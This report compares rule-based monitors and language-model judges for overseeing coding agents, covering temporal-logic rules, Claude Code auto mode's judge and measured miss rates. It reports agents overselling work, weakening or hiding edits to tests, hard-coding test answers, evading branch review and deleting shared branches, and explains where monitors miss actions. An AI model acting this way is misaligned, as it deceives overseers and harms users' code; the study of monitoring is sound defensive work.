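# Rule-based program analysis and language model judges as monitors of coding agents

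## What is being monitored, and the two kinds of monitor

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself, reading and editing files and running commands in a loop until it reports that the task is finished. Developers use them to fix bugs, add features and do routine maintenance, often without watching each step. A monitor is a system that inspects an agent's actions and flags or blocks some of them. Some monitors apply fixed rules, and others ask a second language model to judge the actions.

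### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into operations on a computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message. A single user request can take hundreds of rounds.

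Each use of a tool is an action. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, gives the example of a request to "fix the failing tests". A test is a short program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Of these actions, only the edit changes the software.

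Real sessions are longer. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These contain 2 million actions, a little over a hundred per session on average, and more than 45% of the actions are shell commands. This matters for monitoring because a shell command can do nearly anything the user could do at the keyboard, including changing a file without using the agent's file-editing tool.

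When the session ends, a monitor can inspect the code change, which is the lines that differ between the files before and after, and the trace, which is the ordered record of the agent's actions and their results. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a trace as τ = (e₁, …, e_T), where each e is one recorded event, such as an instruction, a message, a tool call or a tool's output. The order matters because a passing test run proves little about the final code if the agent kept editing afterwards.

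A code change can look clean even when the trace shows a problem. Min and colleagues give the example of an agent that completes its task but leaks an access token into a log along the way. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, recorded three sessions in which an agent altered a test, ran it and then restored the original, so the final files showed no sign of the edit.

A trace is reliable only if it is stored securely. Claude Code saves its traces as plain text on the user's machine, where an agent that can run shell commands may be able to rewrite them. This risk has led to interest in a host record, which is evidence that the machine keeps outside the agent's reach. Ghosh's version combines a signed log of every tool call, a comparison of the files before and after, tests that the host reruns itself, and the operating system's count of network traffic.

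### Where a monitor can act

A monitor can intervene before an action runs, after the session ends, or before the new code is merged into the shared codebase.

A blocking monitor checks an action before it runs and can stop it. In Claude Code, for example, developers can attach hooks, small programs that the harness runs at set moments. A hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name and arguments and can refuse the call. The agent can then receive the reason and try something else. Only a blocking monitor can prevent irreversible damage. Claude Code copies each file before editing it so that users can undo edits, but according to Anthropic's guide, these copies don't cover databases, deployments and other remote systems. The drawback of blocking is that the agent has to wait for the monitor's decision, which can only be based on what has happened so far.

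A monitor that runs after the session has time to analyse the whole trace, so it can compare the agent's closing message with test output from two hundred steps earlier. It cannot stop the agent's actions, but it can alert the user to a false report and show an organisation how often such problems occur.

The remaining point for checks is just before merging. Developers usually work on branches, parallel versions of a project, and merge a branch into the main version once it is ready. A pull request is a proposal to merge. GitHub's *Application card* describes an agent, Copilot cloud agent, that takes a written task, creates a branch, writes the code and opens the pull request. Before the agent asks for human review, its code is scanned for security flaws, checked against a database of known vulnerabilities, searched for exposed passwords and keys, and reviewed by a language model, according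 to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent’s validation tools are now 20% faster* (2026). The agent then tries to fix any problems found. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) announced the same automatic security scans for other companies' agents, including Claude and Codex. GitHub still tells users to review the agent's work thoroughly before they merge it. Checks at this point can keep bad code out of the main version, but they come too late to prevent anything the agent did to other systems while writing the code.

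### Rules and judges

A rule-based monitor computes its verdict from fixed, written rules, without a language model. In a very simple example from Anthropic's guide to hooks, a script compares the path of the file that the agent is about to edit with a list of protected files, and blocks the edit if it finds a match. More elaborate rule-based monitors, such as CodeQL, the security scanner in GitHub's checks, use static analysis, which examines code or a command without running it. Others use trace analysis, which tests the recorded sequence of actions against rules about content and order. A trace rule might flag any session in which the agent reports passing tests but the trace contains no test run. Whoever writes the rules has to define violations in advance, in terms that a program can compute.

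A language model judge, or judge for short, gives a language model the evidence and a policy written in ordinary language, and takes the model's answer as the verdict. The evidence may be one proposed command, a code change or an entire trace, and the policy may run from a sentence to several pages of definitions and worked examples. Claude Code supports judges as hooks too, and Anthropic recommends them "for decisions that require judgment rather than deterministic rules". The policy can use words such as "misleading" or "without permission", which the model then has to apply to cases nobody foresaw, and it may apply them badly.

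The two kinds of monitor can run together. A developer can set a script and a judge to run at the same point in Claude Code, and GitHub runs its scanners and its model-based review on the same change.

### What goes wrong, and how often

Much of the evidence on misbehaving agents comes from staged tests, but *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, covers ordinary use. The study ran a judge over 8,600 real sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work, to look for two behaviours. Overselling means that the agent makes its work sound more complete or better verified than the trace supports. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. Monitor evasion means that the agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission,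 for example by skipping a required review. The study counts this as evasion even if the agent tells the user afterwards.

Both definitions include a lot of minor sloppiness, so the study separated out severe cases. A session counted as severe if the misconduct was flagrant (blatant and persistent, or with evidence of malicious intent) or consequential, such as destruction that is hard to reverse or unreviewed code going straight into live use. The instructions to the judge, Claude Opus 5, include an example that would count on both grounds: an agent removed the review requirement from a project's main branch, merged its own work, which then went live automatically, and put the requirement back. While refining those instructions, the researchers had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue for an innocent reading of each severe case before deciding whether the verdict should stand.

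The judge flagged severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the public SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. The study's headline figure of about 2% for each comes from these sessions alone. Transluce found rates of 0.0% and 0.1% in its own sessions, and pooling the two sets would lower each rate to about 1%. Including milder cases raises the public rates to 14.7% for monitor evasion and 34.7% for overselling.

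These numbers give only a rough sense of scale. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects spelled out review rules in detail, which gave agents more checks to evade. Baumann and colleagues describe the people in their data as early adopters. Most of the public sessions ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The rates also come from a language model judge, one of the two kinds of monitor this report compares. Its designers worked hardest to avoid false severe ratings, and it counted only what the trace alone could prove, so the severe rates are more likely too low than too high.

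### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a monitor inspects 10,000 sessions, of which 200 are bad. The counts below are invented, but the share of bad sessions matches Transluce's 2%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless sessions | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor catches, 160 of 200, or 80%. The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of bad cases that it misses, 40 of 200, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 490 of 9,800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 160 of 650, or about 25%. The base rate is the share of all inspected cases that are bad, 200 of 10,000, or 2%.

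With a 5% false-positive rate, three in four flags are wrong, because harmless sessions outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1. If the base rate fell to 0.2% while recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, precision would drop to about 3%. Low base rates are a particular problem for blocking monitors, which inspect actions rather than sessions. If one session in fifty contains a single bad action, and each session has about a hundred actions, only one action in 5,000 is bad.

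### Three cases

All of these measures require that someone has already decided which cases are bad. That decision is often the difficult part, and it depends on facts that a monitor may not have.

In case A, an agent whose code fails a test edits the test file so that the test passes. This can be reward hacking, which means getting a passing grade without doing the task, or honest maintenance, since tests can contain mistakes too. Transluce's criterion is whether the edited test can still be used to distinguish correct code from incorrect code, so adding a missing field to the test's sample data is a repair, while deleting the check that failed is gaming. A rule can detect that a test file changed if it has a list of what counts as a test file and access to the code change, or to the trace if the agent later restores the file. To flag a weakened test, the rule also needs a sign it can compute,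 such as a drop in the number of checks. A judge needs the edit, the error that prompted it, some statement of what the software should do, and anything the user said about changing tests.

In case B, which comes from Ghosh's experiments with tasks that no honest solution could pass, the agent leaves the tests unchanged. Its function fails on one input, so it adds a line that recognises that input and returns the answer the test expects. Every test now passes, but the function is as wrong as before on all other inputs. To detect this, a rule would need the inputs and expected answers from the tests so that it could look for them in the new code. It would also need a way to distinguish such a line from the legitimate special cases common in ordinary programs, such as handling an empty list or a division by zero. A judge would mainly need to know the function's purpose, because only that determines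 whether the special case belongs there. Either monitor would benefit from seeing how the code performs on inputs the agent never saw.

In case C, a user tells the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent deletes branches on the shared server, where colleagues also keep their work. The incident comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a judge that approves or blocks actions before they run. Anthropic treats the deletion as overreach because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. A rule that parses the command well enough can detect that it deletes something remote, but the command doesn't include the user's request, which is what separates this deletion from one the user wanted. A judge therefore needs the request as well as the command, and a policy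 on how much permission a vague request gives. Neither monitor can determine from the command and the request alone whether a colleague still needs one of the branches. Timing matters more here than in the other two cases, because a reviewer can still catch an edited test or a special case before the code is merged, but a monitor that reads the trace of case C afterwards is too late to prevent the deletion.

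## How a rule-based monitor reaches a verdict

A rule-based monitor first turns the agent's action into something a program can compare, such as a string, a tree or a list of events, and tests the result against a rule. The simplest monitors test the characters of a single command. More powerful ones parse the command, follow data through code, analyze every way a program could run, or check the order of actions across a session.

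### Matching and parsing commands

In Claude Code, developers write deny, ask and allow rules as command patterns, in which an asterisk stands for any text. The harness checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. According to Anthropic, a rule that denies `aws *` therefore blocks every command starting with "aws", even one that a narrower rule allows. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar arrangement for the company's own use of Codex, in which common harmless commands run without approval, while specific dangerous ones need approval or don't run.

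A pattern that allows `npm test *` correctly lets the agent run a project's tests. But suppose a developer allows curl, a download program, to fetch GitHub pages at addresses that start with "http://". If the agent writes the same address with "https://", the pattern doesn't match, and the harness interrupts the user over a harmless download. Text matching can also miss commands it should block, because differently written commands can run the same program. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form the agent usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

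One line of text can also contain several commands. A parser converts the line into a syntax tree, a structure that shows which words are programs, which are their arguments and how the commands connect. OpenAI's *Rules*, part of the Codex documentation, gives the example `git add . && rm -rf /`. The first command prepares files for saving in the project's history, and the second tries to delete everything on the machine. A plain text pattern such as `git add *` would match the whole line. Codex splits the line into two commands, applies the rules to each and takes the strictest result, so allowing the first command doesn't allow the second.

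However, Codex splits only simple chains of plain words. If the line contains a variable, a wildcard or a redirection of output to a file, Codex treats the whole line as one command. A rule that allows `git add` therefore doesn't apply when an agent runs `git add *.py`, a harmless command that stages its Python files.

Monitors can parse program code in the same way. In case A, where the agent edits a failing test, a rule could count the checks in the test file's syntax tree before and after the edit and flag the edit if the count drops. The word "assert" in a comment wouldn't affect the count. The rule would correctly flag an edit that deletes the failing check, but it would also wrongly flag one that merges two checks into one equivalent check. Developers don't have to write every such rule by hand, because *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) generates syntax-tree checks from the instruction files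 that projects keep for agents.

### Following data and covering every run

A syntax tree shows how a line of code is built, but not where its values came from. Taint analysis adds this information. The rule's author lists sources, such as a file of passwords, and sinks, such as a log or a network connection. The analysis marks every value that comes from a source and every value computed from a marked one. If a marked value reaches a sink, the analysis reports it. The author can also list sanitisers, which are functions that make a value safe, so the analysis removes the mark from their output.

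Suppose an agent writes code that reads an access token into a variable, inserts it into a message and writes the message to a log. The logging line refers only to the message, but taint analysis carries the mark from the token to the message and correctly flags the line. If the code first replaces every character of the token with an asterisk, using a new function that isn't on the list of sanitisers, the analysis still flags the line even though the log is harmless.

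*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes similar rules for an agent's tool calls. One forbids sending a message outside the organisation if its content derives from a confidential source. Another forbids tool calls whose arguments derive from untrusted data that has not been validated. Tracking data through an agent is harder than tracking it through a program, because a language model has no variable assignments to follow and any text it has read may have influenced its next call.

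Abstract interpretation covers all possible runs of a program at once. It calculates with descriptions that include every value a variable could take, rather than with particular values. One common description is an interval. Suppose an agent writes a function that divides a total by `n`, the length of a list. The list may be empty, so the analysis describes `n` as [0, ∞). This interval contains zero, so the analysis correctly warns of a possible division by zero. If the agent adds a condition that skips the division for empty lists, the interval at the division becomes [1, ∞) and the warning disappears.

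These descriptions can include values that never occur. If a program sets `step` to 1 when it counts upwards and to −1 when it counts downwards, the smallest interval containing both values is [−1, 1]. That interval includes zero, so the analysis warns that dividing by `step` may cause a division by zero, even though it never can. Designers accept such false alarms because no algorithm can answer these questions exactly for every program. The benefit is that if the analysis models the language correctly and gives no warning, no run of the program can contain the error.

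Barke and Murali suggest applying the same method to an agent's configuration before it starts work. For a customer service agent, for example, the analysis would look for any path on which the agent could issue a refund before anyone had confirmed that the returned item arrived. A warning would mean that the configuration permits a bad run, even if none ever happens. Their essay sets out a research programme and doesn't test the idea.

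### Rules about the order of actions

None of these techniques can express a rule such as "never push code to the shared server unless the tests have passed since the last edit". The push command is the same whether or not the agent ran the tests first, so the monitor has to examine the trace.

Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. In ordinary logic a statement is simply true or false, whereas in temporal logic it is true or false at each step of a trace. The statement "push" is true at the steps where the agent pushes and false at all others. The symbol ¬ means "not". The formula A → B means "if A, then B", and it is false only at steps where A is true and B is false. Further operators refer to other steps:

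- G A ("globally") means that A is true at this step and every later one.
- F A ("finally") means that A is true at this step or some later one.
- O A ("once") means that A is true at this step or was true at some earlier one.
- A S B ("since") means that B is true at this step or some earlier one, and A has been true at every step after that, up to and including this one.

The rule about pushing becomes

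G(push → (¬edit S test_pass)).

The part in the inner brackets means that the tests passed at some point and there has been no edit since. An example trace has four steps: edit, test_pass, edit, push.

| Step | Event | ¬edit S test_pass | push → (¬edit S test_pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edit | False: no tests have passed yet | True: this is not a push |
| 2 | test_pass | True: the tests pass at this step | True: this is not a push |
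| 3 | edit | False: an edit follows the passing tests | True: this is not a push |
| 4 | push | False: the edit at step 3 still follows the last pass | False |

At the fourth step the agent pushes, but the latest passing tests ran on an older version of the code. G requires the formula in the last column to be true at every step, so the trace violates the rule. If the agent had rerun the tests after its second edit and they had passed, the push would have satisfied the rule.

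A monitor doesn't have to reread the trace at each step to compute this. It can store a single value, s, which starts as false, and update it with each event:

sᵢ = test_passᵢ or (not editᵢ and sᵢ₋₁).

On the example trace, s is false, true, false and false. The monitor rejects a push whenever s is false.

This rule correctly rejects the push of untested code. It gives the wrong answer in case A if the agent weakens the failing test, runs it successfully and then pushes. The formula is true because the tests passed after the last edit, but that pass no longer shows that the code works.

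The formula's verdict also depends on how events are labelled. For example, the monitor has to label file changes made by shell commands as edits too. Labelling usually relies on text matching or parsing, so mistakes in those techniques can also make a temporal rule's verdict wrong.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, show how much depends on the labels and the record. They wrote five general rules, each of which requires approval before a certain type of risky action. The rule for destructive actions is

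G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a)),

where ∀a means "for every a". In one recorded session, the agent asks for confirmation of a deletion and then deletes. The monitor labels the two calls as "approval" and "destructive", finds them in the right order and raises no flag.

Kekatos and colleagues then applied the rules to existing recordings from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions are meant to divert agents from office tasks such as banking and email. On runs of the model GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. The recordings contain no approvals, so the condition "once approved" was never true and the rules flagged every action of a risky type. They point out that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where both attackers and ordinary users transfer money, the rules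 flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

A labelling error also affected the first results. The monitor treated the letters "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, so it mislabelled tools for Slack, a messaging service. This and a similar error had reduced detection to 61.6% and raised the share of harmless runs flagged to 31.7%.

### Which rules can block an action

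A blocking monitor can enforce the push rule. When the agent proposes to push at the fourth step, the first three steps already show that the push would break the rule, and no later step could undo the violation.

The rule "every opened file is eventually closed" is written in temporal logic as G(open → F close), where open and close refer to the same file. If the agent opens a file and takes fifty more steps without closing it, the rule is not yet broken, because the agent could still close the file on the next step. A monitor can reach a negative verdict only once the session ends, when there is no action left to block.

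In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider considered monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules stating that some bad thing never happens. Every trace, or sequence of steps, that breaks a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result as two requirements. The sequence of actions must be enough to decide whether the program complied, and a trace that has violated the rule must remain unacceptable whatever the program does next.

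One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. After that, it stops the program if the program tries to send a message. The push rule works the same way, except that new edits and passing test runs can switch its monitor back and forth between its two states.

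Adding a time limit can make an unenforceable rule enforceable. Schneider points out that "no user waits forever for a resource" is not a safety property, because the resource might always become available later. "No user waits longer than a fixed time" is a safety property, because a trace violates it once the time runs out. Similarly, if a rule requires an agent to close each file within twenty steps, a monitor can detect a violation while the session is still running.

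Rules about information flow fail the first of the two requirements. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, which can't be determined from a single trace. Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending anything after reading a file, which also stops harmless messages. Static analysers examine the program and can account for runs that haven't happened, so Schneider excludes them from his class of monitors, and his limit doesn't apply to them.

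The limit is also narrower for monitors that can do more than stop a program. A harness that can add its own actions could close open files before it ends the session, or run the tests before it allows a push.

### Rule languages for agents

Several research groups have designed languages for writing rules about agents. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) divides each rule into a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as the agent being about to run Python code. The check is a list of conditions, each a small function that returns true or false. If all the conditions are true, the harness carries out the enforcement, which is to stop the agent, ask the user, have the model reconsider or perform a fixed action. Under one rule, the harness asks the user before the agent runs any program that both requests a page from an unapproved website and prints something.

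That rule checks for the request and the printing separately, so it doesn't establish that the program prints the page's contents. Wang and colleagues note that data-flow analysis could make the rule more accurate.

One paper tested hand-written rules on a coding agent with prompts from 25 categories of risky code. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. In two categories, the agent's code never contained the flaw the prompt asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91% of cases, which matches the paper's claim of over 90%. Most of the remaining misses came from one category, side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs.

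The researchers also inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. These included all 24 flagged for unsafe deserialisation, which means rebuilding an object from stored bytes. This is dangerous if an attacker supplied the bytes, but in the program the researchers describe, the bytes were written into the code. Taint analysis could have distinguished the two cases. The coding tests contained no harmless tasks, so they don't give a false-positive rate. Evaluating the conditions took about 3 milliseconds, while an agent run took 25 seconds on average.

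AgentSpec's conditions can inspect the trace, but its language has no operators for the order of events, so the developer has to program those checks. *VIGIL* (2026) builds order into its language. Its rules select events by pattern and relate two patterns by their order. They can also use a variable to require that both events concern the same thing. In case C, where the agent deletes branches on a shared server, such a variable could ensure that approval to delete one branch doesn't count as approval to delete another. VIGIL's rules only flag violations and never allow or deny an action.

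### AgentLTL

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one set of temporal rules to score finished sessions, block actions and train models. Its rule language describes each tool call by its name, arguments, result and position in the trace. Built-in conditions test whether the agent called a tool, how often, with which arguments, with what result and in what order. Rules can combine these conditions with temporal operators and range over values found in the trace, as in "for every file the agent read". Developers can also write their own conditions as small programs.

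The language has operators for the future but no "since". Its simplest condition about order, Before, compares only the first use of each tool. On the trace edit, test_pass, edit, push, the first passing test comes before the first push, so a rule built on Before would miss the violation. The push rule can still be written with "weak until", where A W B means that A stays true until B is true, or forever if B never is:

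(¬push W test_pass) and G(edit → (¬push W test_pass)).

The first part forbids pushing before any tests have passed, and the second forbids pushing after an edit until the tests pass again. The example trace breaks the second part. AgentLTL's built-in conditions apply to the whole trace rather than to one step, so a developer would have to supply custom conditions for "push", "edit" and "test_pass" that check the current step.

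Each rule κᵢ has a weight wᵢ. The compliance score of a trace is

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules),

so a trace that follows every rule scores 1 and a trace that violates them all scores 0. The researchers give a weight of 4 to rules about the overall order of calls, 3 to rules about the order of pairs and 3 to rules about the number of calls. Choosing the right branch of a procedure has a weight of 2, using arguments from the prompt 1.5, and getting every argument exactly right 1. With one rule of each type the total is 14.5, and a trace that breaks only the overall order scores 1 − 4/14.5, or about 0.72. The weights are a design choice, and a high score can hide the violation of a single important rule.

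To block actions, the harness adds each proposed call to the trace so far and checks whether any rule is now certain to fail. This is Schneider's criterion, and AgentLTL checks rules that don't meet it only at the end of the session.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve types of procedure, such as loops and branching tasks, with up to 50 required calls. The tools did simple arithmetic and had uninformative names, so the tests measured whether models followed instructions rather than whether they could write software. Each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings. In the baseline setting, the harness only scored the finished trace. In the "block-and-warn" setting, it blocked any call that broke a rule and returned a warning, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. In the "soft-block" setting, it blocked every call that broke a rule and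 ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance: baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct answers: baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 56% | 79% | 33% |
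| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 83% | 77% | 60% |

Blocking with a warning improved compliance for five of the seven models. It also reduced the share of correct answers for five of the seven, although large gains for Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept the average slightly above the baseline. Some models had been getting the right answer in ways the rules didn't allow.

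Soft-block produced the fewest correct answers for five models. It also produced the lowest compliance for three, although the number given in the paper's text is four. Elkoussy and Perez explain that ending a run removes the model's chance to recover. In the baseline setting, a model could make a call out of order and still complete the remaining steps. A terminated run gives no answer and loses compliance points for required calls it never reached. Its low score therefore doesn't mean the agent did more damage. In a coding session, stopping after a destructive command may be worth leaving the task unfinished, but the score doesn't measure prevented harm.

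The same score can serve as a reward in training. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward that combined compliance, correct answers and similarity to a reference trace. On the full benchmark, its compliance score rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%.

### Comparing a rule with a judge

Elkoussy and Perez also compared one of their rules with a language model judge. They asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects and collected 1,917 traces. The rule required every file path, function name and other identifier in the answer to appear in a file the agent had opened. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the question, the trace and the answer, and decided whether the trace supported every claim.

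The two gave the same verdict on 77.6% of traces. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.09, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Both figures can be right because both monitors rejected most answers. The rule accepted 20.9% and the judge 6.4%. If their verdicts had been unrelated, they would both have accepted 0.209 × 0.064, or about 1%, and both rejected 0.791 × 0.936, or about 74%. Chance alone would therefore give about 75.4% agreement, and

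kappa = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09.

These figures also imply that only about 2.5% of the answers passed both the rule and the judge. About 18% passed only the rule, and about 4% passed only the judge. The rule therefore rejected more than half of the answers that the judge accepted, which doesn't fit Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats the rule as a necessary but insufficient condition.

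Some of the disagreement comes from how the rule works. It accepts any answer that contains no identifiers, including "I don't know". When the researchers told the models to answer only from files they had read, 92% of the answers the rule accepted from Qwen3.5-397B were such refusals. The rule also accepts an answer that names the wrong file, as long as the agent opened that file. It rejects a path that the agent saw only in a directory listing, whereas the judge's instructions allow evidence from any tool result. The study had no human verdicts on whether the traces supported the answers, so its agreement figures can't show which monitor was right more often.

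## How a language model judge reaches a verdict

The developer of a judge has to choose what evidence to include, how to word the policy, what form the answer should take and what happens after a flag.

### The parts of a judge

Extra evidence, such as the whole trace instead of a single command, lets a judge check more. But the extra evidence takes longer to read and may include text that the agent or an attacker wrote to influence the verdict. The policy is usually a list of forbidden actions, with exceptions and some guidance on borderline cases.

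The simplest verdict is yes or no. A judge can instead give a score, and the monitor flags every case that scores at or above a chosen threshold. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a judge that rated the harm in finished sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0, deleting rows from a live company database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The judge also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic set the threshold for serious harm at 7. A threshold of 5 would catch more harmful sessions but would also flag more minor ones. A developer can change the threshold without rerunning the judge, whereas making a yes-or-no judge more cautious requires rewriting its instructions and running it again.

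After a flag, a blocking monitor can refuse the action outright or ask the user to decide.

### The fixed rules in Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode uses a judge in place of the prompts that ask a user to approve each action. Anthropic designed it to block deletions like the one in case C, and made it the default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

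Fixed rules settle most actions without the judge. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the harness first applies the developer's allow, ask and deny rules. It then approves actions that only read, such as a file search, and edits to files in the project's directory. Everything else goes to the judge, including most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The harness also sends the judge any edit to certain protected files, such as Claude Code's configuration, even if an allow rule matches.

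When a session enters auto mode, the harness suspends allow rules that would let the agent run any code, such as a rule that allows every Python command. Otherwise the judge would never receive the commands that can do the most damage. Narrow rules, such as one that allows `npm test`, stay in force. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can approve a destructive argument that the rule's author didn't anticipate. An optional setting sends nearly every shell command to the judge but adds a delay.

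The harness approves ordinary edits, so the judge doesn't rule on the edited test in case A or the special case in case B if the agent makes the change with its file-editing tool. Anthropic's reasons are that routine coding shouldn't have to wait for a judge and that developers can review edits through version control. The default policy now has an entry against disabling tests that guard security features, such as access checks. Since ordinary edits skip the judge, it can presumably apply this entry only to shell commands that change a test, or to later steps such as committing the change.

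In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of this gap by giving Claude Code 128 requests about deploying and running software, each deliberately vague about the action's target, reach or risk. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and 36.8% of them were edits inside the project, which the judge never received. The gap was widest in clean-up tasks, where agents often edited files directly because the usual command-line tool was missing. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the overreaching actions in those tasks.

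### A fast first answer and a slower second one

The judge works in two stages. In the first, a language model reads the policy and the evidence and answers with a single token (the smallest unit of text it can produce), either yes to block or no to allow. The prompt ends with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs at once. If it is yes, the model receives the same text again, except that the last instruction is now to reason carefully before deciding. This second answer determines whether the action is blocked.

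A two-stage judge reserves its slow, expensive second stage for the few actions that look suspicious. That stage also costs less than its length suggests, because the servers can reuse their earlier work on the shared text. Because the second stage can only withdraw flags, it can lower the false-positive rate but can't reduce the miss rate, which it will usually raise.

Anthropic's results from March 2026 show both effects. The company tested the judge, then running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

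| | False-positive rate, real traffic (n = 10,000) | Miss rate, overeager actions (n = 52) | Miss rate, synthetic data theft (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage withdrew about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also withdrew some correct flags. If x is the share of correctly flagged overeager actions that the second stage then allowed,

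0.066 + 0.934x = 0.17,

so x is about 0.11. The same calculation for data theft gives about 0.04. About three in five of the overeager actions that got through were therefore ones that the first stage had flagged.

Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions in which the agent was trying to solve the user's problem. But 17% of 52 is nine actions, so few that the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also omits any overeager actions that nobody noticed, and a judge might also find those harder to catch.

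### A policy in plain language

The judge's instructions are a fixed template with slots for the policy. The template includes guidance on working out what a command really does. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge should evaluate the script's contents. Under the template, anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction.

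The current version has four slots, which Anthropic describes in its configuration guide. The environment slot lists the repositories, web domains and storage that the organisation trusts. By default the judge trusts only the working directory and the servers already linked to the repository, so it treats any other destination as a possible leak. The other three slots hold rules written as ordinary descriptions. The judge applies them in a fixed order, with the user's consent as the last step:

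1. A hard-deny rule blocks an action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending data to outsiders.
2. A soft-deny rule blocks an action unless an exception or the user's consent applies. The built-in ones cover actions such as updating live systems.
3. An allow rule makes an exception to a soft-deny rule.
4. Explicit consent lifts any remaining soft block, but only if the user's message specifically describes the action.

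A request to "clean up the repo" therefore doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites history on the shared server, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. By the same test, the judge should block the deletion in case C.

The harness ignores policy slots in a project's own settings files, because a downloaded repository could otherwise add its own exceptions. Users can add restrictions during the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the judge should block pushes until the user lifts the ban. The restriction exists only in the conversation, so condensing a long session can remove it. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

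In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the judge treated this as permission for a force-push. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the judge treated that approval as still in force. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

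People often give permission by implication, which probably makes consent hard to judge. A judge strict enough to reject every vague request would also block much of what users want. This difficulty may also explain why the second stage loses correct flags, since a model that reasons for longer has more chances to find something that resembles consent. Hard-deny rules avoid the problem for data theft by making consent irrelevant, but the judge still has to decide which actions count as data theft.

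### Evidence withheld from the judge

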